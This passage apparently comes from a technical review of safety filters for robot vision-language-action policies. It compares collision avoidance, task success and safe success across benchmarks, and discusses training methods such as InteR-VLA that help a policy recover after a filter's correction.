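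A policy can fail a task without colliding even when no filter is running. In the *LIBERO-Safety* test with hand-held objects, an unfiltered π0.5 trained on 500 collision-free demonstrations per task collided in 10.0% of episodes and completed 51.3%, so 38.7% ended with neither a collision nor a success. In failed episodes across the benchmark, robots often hesitated or oscillated until time ran out, got stuck in awkward poses, or picked up the wrong object. A filter would not fix these problems even if it prevented every collision.

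### Which tasks lose the most

The overall safe success rates hide large differences between suites:

| Suite | AEGIS, Wilkinson and colleagues | VLPSA | AEGIS, Zhen and colleagues | WBAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 59.8% | 66.5% | 57.5% | 64.0% |
| Goal | 76.8% | 53.2% | 72.8% | 58.0% |
| Object | 55.0% | 38.2% | 47.5% | 66.8% |
| Long | 26.0% | 50.2% | 26.5% | 48.8% |

In both studies, the wider filter was more than 20 points better than AEGIS in the Long suite and clearly worse in the Goal suite. AEGIS guards against only one obstacle, so it leaves the robot more room among the other objects.

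An ablation by Zhen and colleagues supports this explanation. In a version of AEGIS with a newer object detector, they put ellipsoids around every object unrelated to the task, not just the designated obstacle. The share of episodes without a collision rose from 72.9% to 82.8%, but task success fell from 63.7% to 50.6%, below the unfiltered policy's 58.6%. In the Goal suite, safe success fell from 76.8% to 52.3%.

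WBAG protects more of the robot than this version does, yet it completed 60.1% of tasks. Its shapes fit the objects more closely, which suggests that much of the loss in task success comes from loose shapes that cover free space, rather than from protection itself.

The two wider filters had opposite effects on task success in the Object suite. VLPSA lowered it from 49.5% to 39.0%, while AEGIS raised it to 68.2%. VLPSA still raised safe success from 20.8% to 38.2%, because almost none of its successes involved a collision. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, failures occur when the filter pushes the policy off its path and the policy then tries to pick up an object that the filter blocks it from touching.

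VLPSA completed 38.0% of Object tasks without the extra sample points on the held object, about as many as with them, so protecting that object doesn't explain the loss. Whole-arm protection doesn't always reduce success, since WBAG raised it from 60.5% to 66.8% in the same suite. VLPSA represents obstacles as a grid of occupied cells and WBAG represents them as fitted shapes, but no experiment isolates the effect of this difference.

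### What counts as a collision

Wilkinson and colleagues describe the original SafeLIBERO test as counting a collision when the obstacle moves by more than 1 mm. Zhen and colleagues allow 1 cm but check every object unrelated to the task. Only the first test would count a collision if the obstacle were a milk carton and the gripper nudged it by 3 mm, while only the second would count the forearm knocking over a glass that isn't the designated obstacle. Neither test counts contact that doesn't move anything.

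Counting contacts directly would catch such a touch, but the simulator's collision shapes are oversized, so it would also count some contacts across a visible gap. Wilkinson and colleagues count a collision only if the visible surfaces overlap or if the obstacle moves without a recorded contact.

This rule affects the measured collision rate more for a good filter than for an unfiltered policy. It confirmed 89% of the recorded collisions for the unfiltered VLA but only 41% for VLPSA. If these shares also hold for whole episodes, counting every recorded contact would raise VLPSA's collision rate from 8.8% to about 21% and the unfiltered VLA's from 77% to about 86%.

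The main conclusions don't depend on this choice, since every statistically clear difference between the methods remained under the 1 mm test. VLPSA moved slightly ahead of AEGIS in overall safe success, but the gap was within the margin of error, so the two are best treated as equal on that measure.

Benchmarks also differ in what happens after a collision. SafeLIBERO lets the episode continue, while *LIBERO-Safety* ends it and records a failure, as it also does if the gripper presses too hard on a delicate object. Its "success rate" therefore counts only tasks completed safely. Under such a rule, the unfiltered policy in Wilkinson and colleagues' evaluation would score about 18% instead of 49%, and VLPSA's benefit would grow from 6 percentage points to 34.

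### Why the studies disagree

The effect of AEGIS on the task success of π0.5 varies a great deal between evaluations on the same benchmark:

| Evaluation | All suites, no filter | All suites, AEGIS | Long, no filter | Long, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, translation only | 50.9% | 68.1% | 35.8% | 43.8% |
| Hu and colleagues, full actions | 57.8% | 67.5% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | 49.1% | 68.1% | 39.5% | 45.0% |
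| Zhen and colleagues | 58.6% | 62.3% | 56.3% | 34.0% |

Filtering improves task success least where the unfiltered policy does best. In the Long suite, AEGIS raises success when the baseline is below 40% and lowers it when the baseline is above 54%. A paper with a weak baseline can therefore report a gain where another reports a loss, even if the filter behaves similarly in both.

A filter can raise task success only if collisions were causing failures. An obstacle that falls in front of the target ruins the task, but one that the arm brushes aside may not. *Your Model Already Knows* tests KNOWS with moving obstacles of both kinds. In the Object suite, the unfiltered policy completed only 9% of the episodes in which it hit something, and KNOWS raised overall success from 48.5% to 78.5%. In the Spatial suite, the unfiltered policy completed 85% of such episodes, and KNOWS lowered overall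 success from 86.5% to 66.5%, although safe success rose in both suites.

**Policy.** The OpenVLA policy in *SafeDojo*, which lost about 20 points of task success with AEGIS, had trained on collision-free demonstrations. Its safe success before filtering was about twice that of π0.5, so AEGIS had fewer collisions to prevent. The filter may also have disrupted safe motions, if the policy's learned detours passed through the loose ellipsoid around the obstacle. The CBF filter in the PACS tests did even worse, but with small policies that had each learned one task. Huang and colleagues' training method aims to make policies more tolerant of corrections.

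When Zhen and colleagues replaced AEGIS's object detector with a newer one and kept the rest of the filter the same, safe success rose from 51.1% to 55.6%. A badly placed ellipsoid around an obstacle can lead to a collision on one side and block free space on the other. Wilkinson and colleagues measured a higher avoidance rate for AEGIS, perhaps partly because they used true obstacle labels.

### Which rate answers which question

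Collision avoidance measures how well a filter protects the surroundings, safe success measures how often the robot does its job without harm, and task success measures how much of its ability the policy keeps when filtered.

VLAs often complete tasks unsafely, even in benchmarks not designed around added obstacles. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) tested several VLAs on simulated household tasks from RoboCasa-365 and counted collisions with fixtures, disturbed objects and unsafe handling as violations. In one group of models, task success ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but between 45.5% and 47.5% of each model's successes were unsafe. The model with the highest success rate ranked sixth of nine on safety. If a filter lowered that model's task success, most of the lost successes might be unsafe ones.

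Safe success has a blind spot too, because it treats a harmless failure and a failure with a collision alike. AEGIS and VLPSA are nearly equal on it, although AEGIS had three times as many episodes with a collision. One way to include every outcome is to choose a cost c for an episode with a collision, measured in completed tasks, and calculate

value = task success − c × collision rate

With Wilkinson and colleagues' figures, this gives 68.1 − 27.0c for AEGIS and 55.5 − 8.8c for VLPSA, so VLPSA is the better choice if a collision is worse than losing about 0.7 of a completed task. With Zhen and colleagues' figures, WBAG overtakes AEGIS at c ≈ 0.08, so it is better even if the penalty for collisions is small. Knocking over a box of pudding might warrant a very small penalty, while breaking a glass could be far worse than failing one task.

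Filtering can also make tasks take longer. In Wilkinson and colleagues' evaluation, successful episodes took an average of 161 steps without a filter, 178 with AEGIS and 174 with VLPSA. Hu and colleagues measured a slight decrease in average episode length with AEGIS, but their average includes failed episodes that ran until the time limit. AEGIS had fewer of those, so it may still have slowed the robot's motion.

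### What a fair test would need

A fair test would run each task with and without the hazard, and with and without the filter in each case. None of the three SafeLIBERO evaluations reports how the filtered policy performs without the added obstacle. That condition would show how often a filter interferes unnecessarily, for instance because it treats the table or the target as an obstacle.

The evaluation also needs a control that separates the hazard's visual effect on the policy from the effect of collisions. In a simulator, the obstacle can be visible but let the arm pass through it. Any drop in the unfiltered policy's success would then come from the changed image.

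The four conditions should also use the same episodes. Hugging Face recommends using the same random seed and fixed starting states, and running all the episodes of a task in a single batch. It also advises averaging over three seeds, because success rates can vary by a few percent between them. Bolla's world-model tests also matched the policy's sampling noise.

Pairing episodes makes small drops in task success easier to detect. With 400 separate episodes per condition and success rates near 50%, the difference between two conditions has a 95% interval of about ±7 percentage points. If the episodes are paired and only 10% of the pairs have different outcomes, the interval shrinks to about ±3 points.

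Paired results also show how many episodes a filter rescued and how many it spoiled. Zhen and colleagues used identical starting states but report only totals, in which WBAG raised task success by 1.5 points. The filter may have rescued 1.5% of episodes and spoiled none, or rescued 30% and spoiled 28.5%. In the second case, a filter that interfered less with episodes that were going well could raise task success much further.

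## Training policies to recover after a correction

A filter can keep the arm clear of an obstacle and still cause the task to fail, because the policy may be unable to continue from where the correction leaves the arm. Intervention shift is the change in the states a policy encounters caused by a filter altering its actions.

Suppose a policy has learned to carry a bowl about 15 cm above the table, and a tall carton stands in the way:

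1. The filter's corrections make the gripper slide up and over the carton, to a height of 30 cm.
2. At the next call, the policy receives images and joint angles from a height that none of its demonstrations include.
3. It still returns a chunk, but the actions are unreliable. The arm may hover, drift sideways or drop the bowl too early.
4. No obstacle is near, so the filter passes these actions unchanged. They take the arm to another unfamiliar position, and the errors build up until time runs out.

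Hu and colleagues saw AEGIS's corrections sometimes drive the arm to heights that were rare in π0.5's training data. At those heights, the policy behaved erratically and did not get back to the goal. Braking along the policy's own path avoids most of this shift away from the training data, but it can't take the arm around an obstacle such as a carton.

In *VLA-Stem*, Zou, Yu and colleagues (2026) found similar failures with an AEGIS-type filter that also guarded parts of the arm. On a simulated cube-picking task with static obstacles, 62% of episodes ended with neither a collision nor a success. Without obstacles, the same π0.5 policy failed in 28% of episodes. Small corrections close to the cube often spoiled the grasp, and large obstacles pushed the arm so far off its usual path that it rarely recovered. With moving obstacles, the grasp sometimes failed before the arm reached the harder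 crossing, so part of the filter's low collision rate came from runs that failed early.

Even when the policy recovers, it loses time. In the sorting task of *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, recovery after a CBF correction usually took a few seconds.

### Why ordinary demonstrations are not enough

A skilled demonstrator rarely strays from a good path, so the recordings contain little about how to return to one. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analyse how much this can matter. In the worst cases, the error over a whole run is at least proportional to

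C^T × the error on the demonstrations

where T is the number of steps and C is greater than 1. With C = 1.05 and 100 steps, the factor C^T is about 130. A policy can therefore imitate its demonstrations closely and still go badly wrong when it controls the robot.

One remedy is to add random noise to the demonstrator's actions during recording, so that the data include small deviations and the actions that correct them. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove that this prevents the exponential growth of error if the demonstrator can recover from bounded disturbances. Recording these data doesn't require running the learned policy first. But a filter's corrections are often larger than such noise, and they are always biased away from the obstacle.

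Recordings of recovery from larger disturbances can help too. *RePO-VLA* (2026) trained a policy on episodes in which a person steered the robot back on course. When someone disturbed the robot or the objects in two real tasks, the policy trained with four times the original amount of recovery data had an average success rate 55 percentage points higher than π0.5's. Some of that gain comes from the training method, and the disturbances did not come from a safety filter.

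### The coverage proposition

InteR-VLA, the training method that Huang and colleagues propose, adds demonstrations that complete the task along different paths. Their argument for it compares three distributions of states: p₀ for the ordinary demonstrations, p_ν for the added ones, and p_𝕊 for the states that the policy meets when the filter is on. If a fraction β of the combined data comes from the added demonstrations, the combined distribution is

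p_D′ = (1 − β)·p₀ + β·p_ν

They measure the difference between two distributions by the total variation distance,

TV(q, r) = ∫ |q(s) − r(s)| ds

which is 0 if the two are identical and 2 if they don't overlap at all. The proposition is then:

if TV(p_ν, p_𝕊) < TV(p₀, p_𝕊), then TV(p_D′, p_𝕊) < TV(p₀, p_𝕊) for every β > 0

In words, if the added demonstrations resemble filtered behaviour more than the ordinary ones do, adding them brings the training data closer to filtered behaviour. The proof uses the triangle inequality:

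TV(p_D′, p_𝕊) ≤ (1 − β)·TV(p₀, p_𝕊) + β·TV(p_ν, p_𝕊)

If the distances on the right are 1.8 and 1.2 and β is 0.75, the combined data are at a distance of at most 0.45 + 0.90 = 1.35.

This argument proves very little because its premise already assumes most of the conclusion. Huang and colleagues do not report measuring either distance. They also treat p_𝕊 as fixed, although retraining changes the policy and therefore which states it encounters.

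Closer coverage doesn't imply success either. The policy may learn poor actions from the right states, or lack data for the moment that decides whether the task succeeds, such as the grasp. The distance measure also ignores the size of the gap between sets of paths that don't overlap. The distance is 2 whether they are 1 cm or 30 cm apart, but a neural network is much more likely to cope with a 1 cm gap.

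The premise may even fail for one of InteR-VLA's own data sets, because a state includes the camera images, and images without an obstacle in the path can hardly overlap with images that show one. If the premise does fail, the way the network generalises must explain why these data still helped in the experiments, and the proposition does not account for generalisation.

### Two ways to collect the demonstrations

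Both versions of InteR-VLA start with 50 ordinary demonstrations of a task and add 150 others:

- **Varied paths.** Nothing blocks the way, but the demonstrator takes a curved path or one that is shifted to the left or right.
- **Several ways round.** An obstacle blocks the direct path, and the demonstrator passes above it, to its left or to its right.

The first version needs no knowledge of the hazards the robot will face. The second shows the policy the kind of detour a filter is likely to force. Neither requires running the policy or the filter while collecting data. For comparison, Huang and colleagues trained the same models on 50 ordinary demonstrations plus 150 more of the same kind, so every policy was trained on 200 demonstrations.

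### Results on a real arm

The two tasks were putting a sponge into a basket and pushing a drawer shut. An obstacle blocked the direct path in every run. The filter followed the design of AEGIS. The table shows task success rates over 20 runs per condition.

| Task | Model | Ordinary data, no filter | Ordinary data, filter | Varied paths, filter | Several ways round, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
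| Sponge | π0.5 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Drawer | π0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Sponge | GR00T N1.5 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Drawer | GR00T N1.5 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

None of the 240 filtered runs had a collision, so their safe success rates equal their task success rates. Every unfiltered run had a collision, so the safe success rates in the first column of results are all zero.

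With ordinary training data, adding the filter cut π0.5's successful runs from six to one on the sponge task and from nine to one on the drawer task. Huang and colleagues also scored partial progress on the sponge task, with milestones for approaching, grasping, moving and placing the sponge. The average score fell from 0.38 to 0.13, so if the milestones count equally, the filtered arm seldom got as far as grasping the sponge.

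GR00T was less sensitive to the filter. With the filter, it had one more success on the sponge task and six fewer on the drawer task, and with 20 runs per condition, even the drop from 14 to 8 could be chance. The size of the shift evidently depends on the policy as well as the filter, but it is unclear from the experiments why GR00T was less affected.

The added demonstrations raised π0.5 from one success in 20 to between 13 and 18, far more than chance could explain. They raised GR00T from 8 to between 14 and 18, though its smallest gain could again be due to chance.

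### Unseen obstacles, less data and another task

The advantage persisted when Huang and colleagues made the obstacles up to twice as wide and 1.3 times as tall as those in the training data, replaced them with other objects, or moved them to new places. In every setting, both versions of InteR-VLA had a safe success rate at least 0.20 higher than the filtered policy trained on ordinary data. Practice with obstacles did not always help. On the sponge task with the obstacle in a new place, GR00T reached 0.70 with varied paths and 0.65 with several ways round.

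One harder layout had two obstacles in the path to the basket, and another had an unfamiliar gooseneck-shaped object in front of the drawer. π0.5 completed at least 55% of runs when trained with either kind of added data, compared with 0% and 5% when trained on ordinary data.

InteR-VLA also worked with less data. On the sponge task, the kind of demonstration mattered much more than the number. Adding 50 demonstrations instead of 150 gave π0.5 a safe success rate of 0.60 with several ways round and 0.50 with varied paths, while adding 150 ordinary demonstrations gave only 0.05.

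In another test, the safe success rate rose with the number of routes around the obstacle, while the total amount of data stayed the same. But the one-route version went above the obstacle, while the two-route version went left and right. Because the direction of the routes changed along with their number, the test can't separate the two effects.

The most useful result for developers may be that detours learned on one task can help on another. Huang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 100 sponge demonstrations that covered several detours and 100 ordinary drawer demonstrations. Its safe success rate on the drawer task was 0.65, compared with 0.05 with ordinary data alone and 0.90 with detours recorded on the drawer task itself. If this holds more widely, developers could record detours for a few tasks and ordinary demonstrations for the rest. So far, the evidence covers one pair of tasks on the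 same arm.

### With the filter removed

The added data did not make the filter unnecessary. Huang and colleagues ran the retrained π0.5 policies on the sponge task without it and counted the runs without a collision:

| Obstacles | Varied paths, no filter | Several ways round, no filter | Either, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like those in training | 0.80 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

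A policy trained with a safety mechanism still needs that mechanism after training. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that the safety guarantee applies to the filtered actions, not to the policy itself.

Some of InteR-VLA's gain in safe success may come from needing fewer corrections rather than from recovering better after them. In the test without the filter, π0.5 trained on ordinary data hit the obstacle in every run, while the retrained policies often missed it, so the filter probably had less to correct. Huang and colleagues could separate the two effects by reporting how often the filter intervened, or by starting each policy from the positions where corrections tend to leave the arm.

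Surprisingly, the policy with no practice at avoiding obstacles collided less often. The difference on familiar obstacles is only three runs in 20, so it may be due to chance. Or this policy may often have taken one of its offset paths and happened to miss the obstacle.

### What retraining costs

AEGIS's main advantage is that it works with an existing policy. In their hardware demonstrations, Hu and colleagues used a version of π0.5 that they had not fine-tuned. InteR-VLA lacks this advantage because someone has to record new demonstrations and retrain the model. The extra work is small if the developer was going to fine-tune the model for the task anyway, since the number of demonstrations can stay the same.

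More variety is not always better. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) found that differences in speed between demonstrators can interfere with policy learning, and it also lists pointless pauses as harmful. This suggests varying the path but keeping the pace consistent. InteR-VLA was tested on only two tasks, both short, so it is unclear whether it would help with longer ones, where AEGIS's success rate drops most.

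Zou and colleagues' results are a further reason for caution, because they show that learning detours can damage other skills. They fine-tuned a separate VLA for each task and type of obstacle, on detours from a motion planner, and ran it without a filter. Compared with the original π0.5, safe success rose from 3% to 28% on cube-picking with static obstacles but fell from 17% to under 1% on cube-stacking. Performance was best with 1,500 demonstrations and declined with 2,000. The retrained policies often failed at precise grasps that the original could manage. These results don't contradict InteR-VLA, which keeps the filter.

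### Learning with the corrections switched on

Reinforcement learning can expose a policy to the filter's actual corrections. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the same filter runs during training and deployment, so the policy learns from the consequences of each override and develops strategies that avoid unnecessary ones. This addresses intervention shift directly, but training requires a great many filtered episodes, which take a lot of compute with a large VLA.

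Ma and colleagues also keep their constraint layer on during training, but their policy learns from recorded demonstrations. With limits on both position and speed, π0.5 trained this way succeeded in 81.5% of runs, compared with 76.25% when a projection corrected its actions only at run time. However, the training data contain no new states, so a policy would not learn from this method what to do after a filter has pushed the arm somewhere unfamiliar.

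Zou and colleagues leave the VLA unchanged and train a much smaller policy, called VLA-Stem, to carry out its plans. VLA-Stem receives the path in the VLA's current chunk, the arm's state, and the position and size of each obstacle, and it chooses every action. Its training reward depends on task success, collisions and the distance d from the nearest part of the path ahead:

r_follow = exp(−k·d)

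where k sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. The reward doesn't depend on when the arm reaches each point, so the policy can wait for an obstacle to pass or make a detour and rejoin the path later.

To teach recovery, VLA-Stem first trains a teacher that receives the target object's location as an extra input, then trains a student to imitate the teacher without that input. On a task of putting objects into a container, removing the teacher cut average success from 63% to 14%.

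Across six simulated settings with obstacles, VLA-Stem completed 53% of episodes safely, compared with 24% for the better of two AEGIS-type filters. Training took about 82 million simulated steps. No filter checks the policy's actions, so it has no safety guarantee. It collided in 21% of episodes on average. On a real arm, where markers on the obstacles gave their positions, VLA-Stem collided in 20 to 40% of runs, compared with 73 to 100% for the VLA alone.
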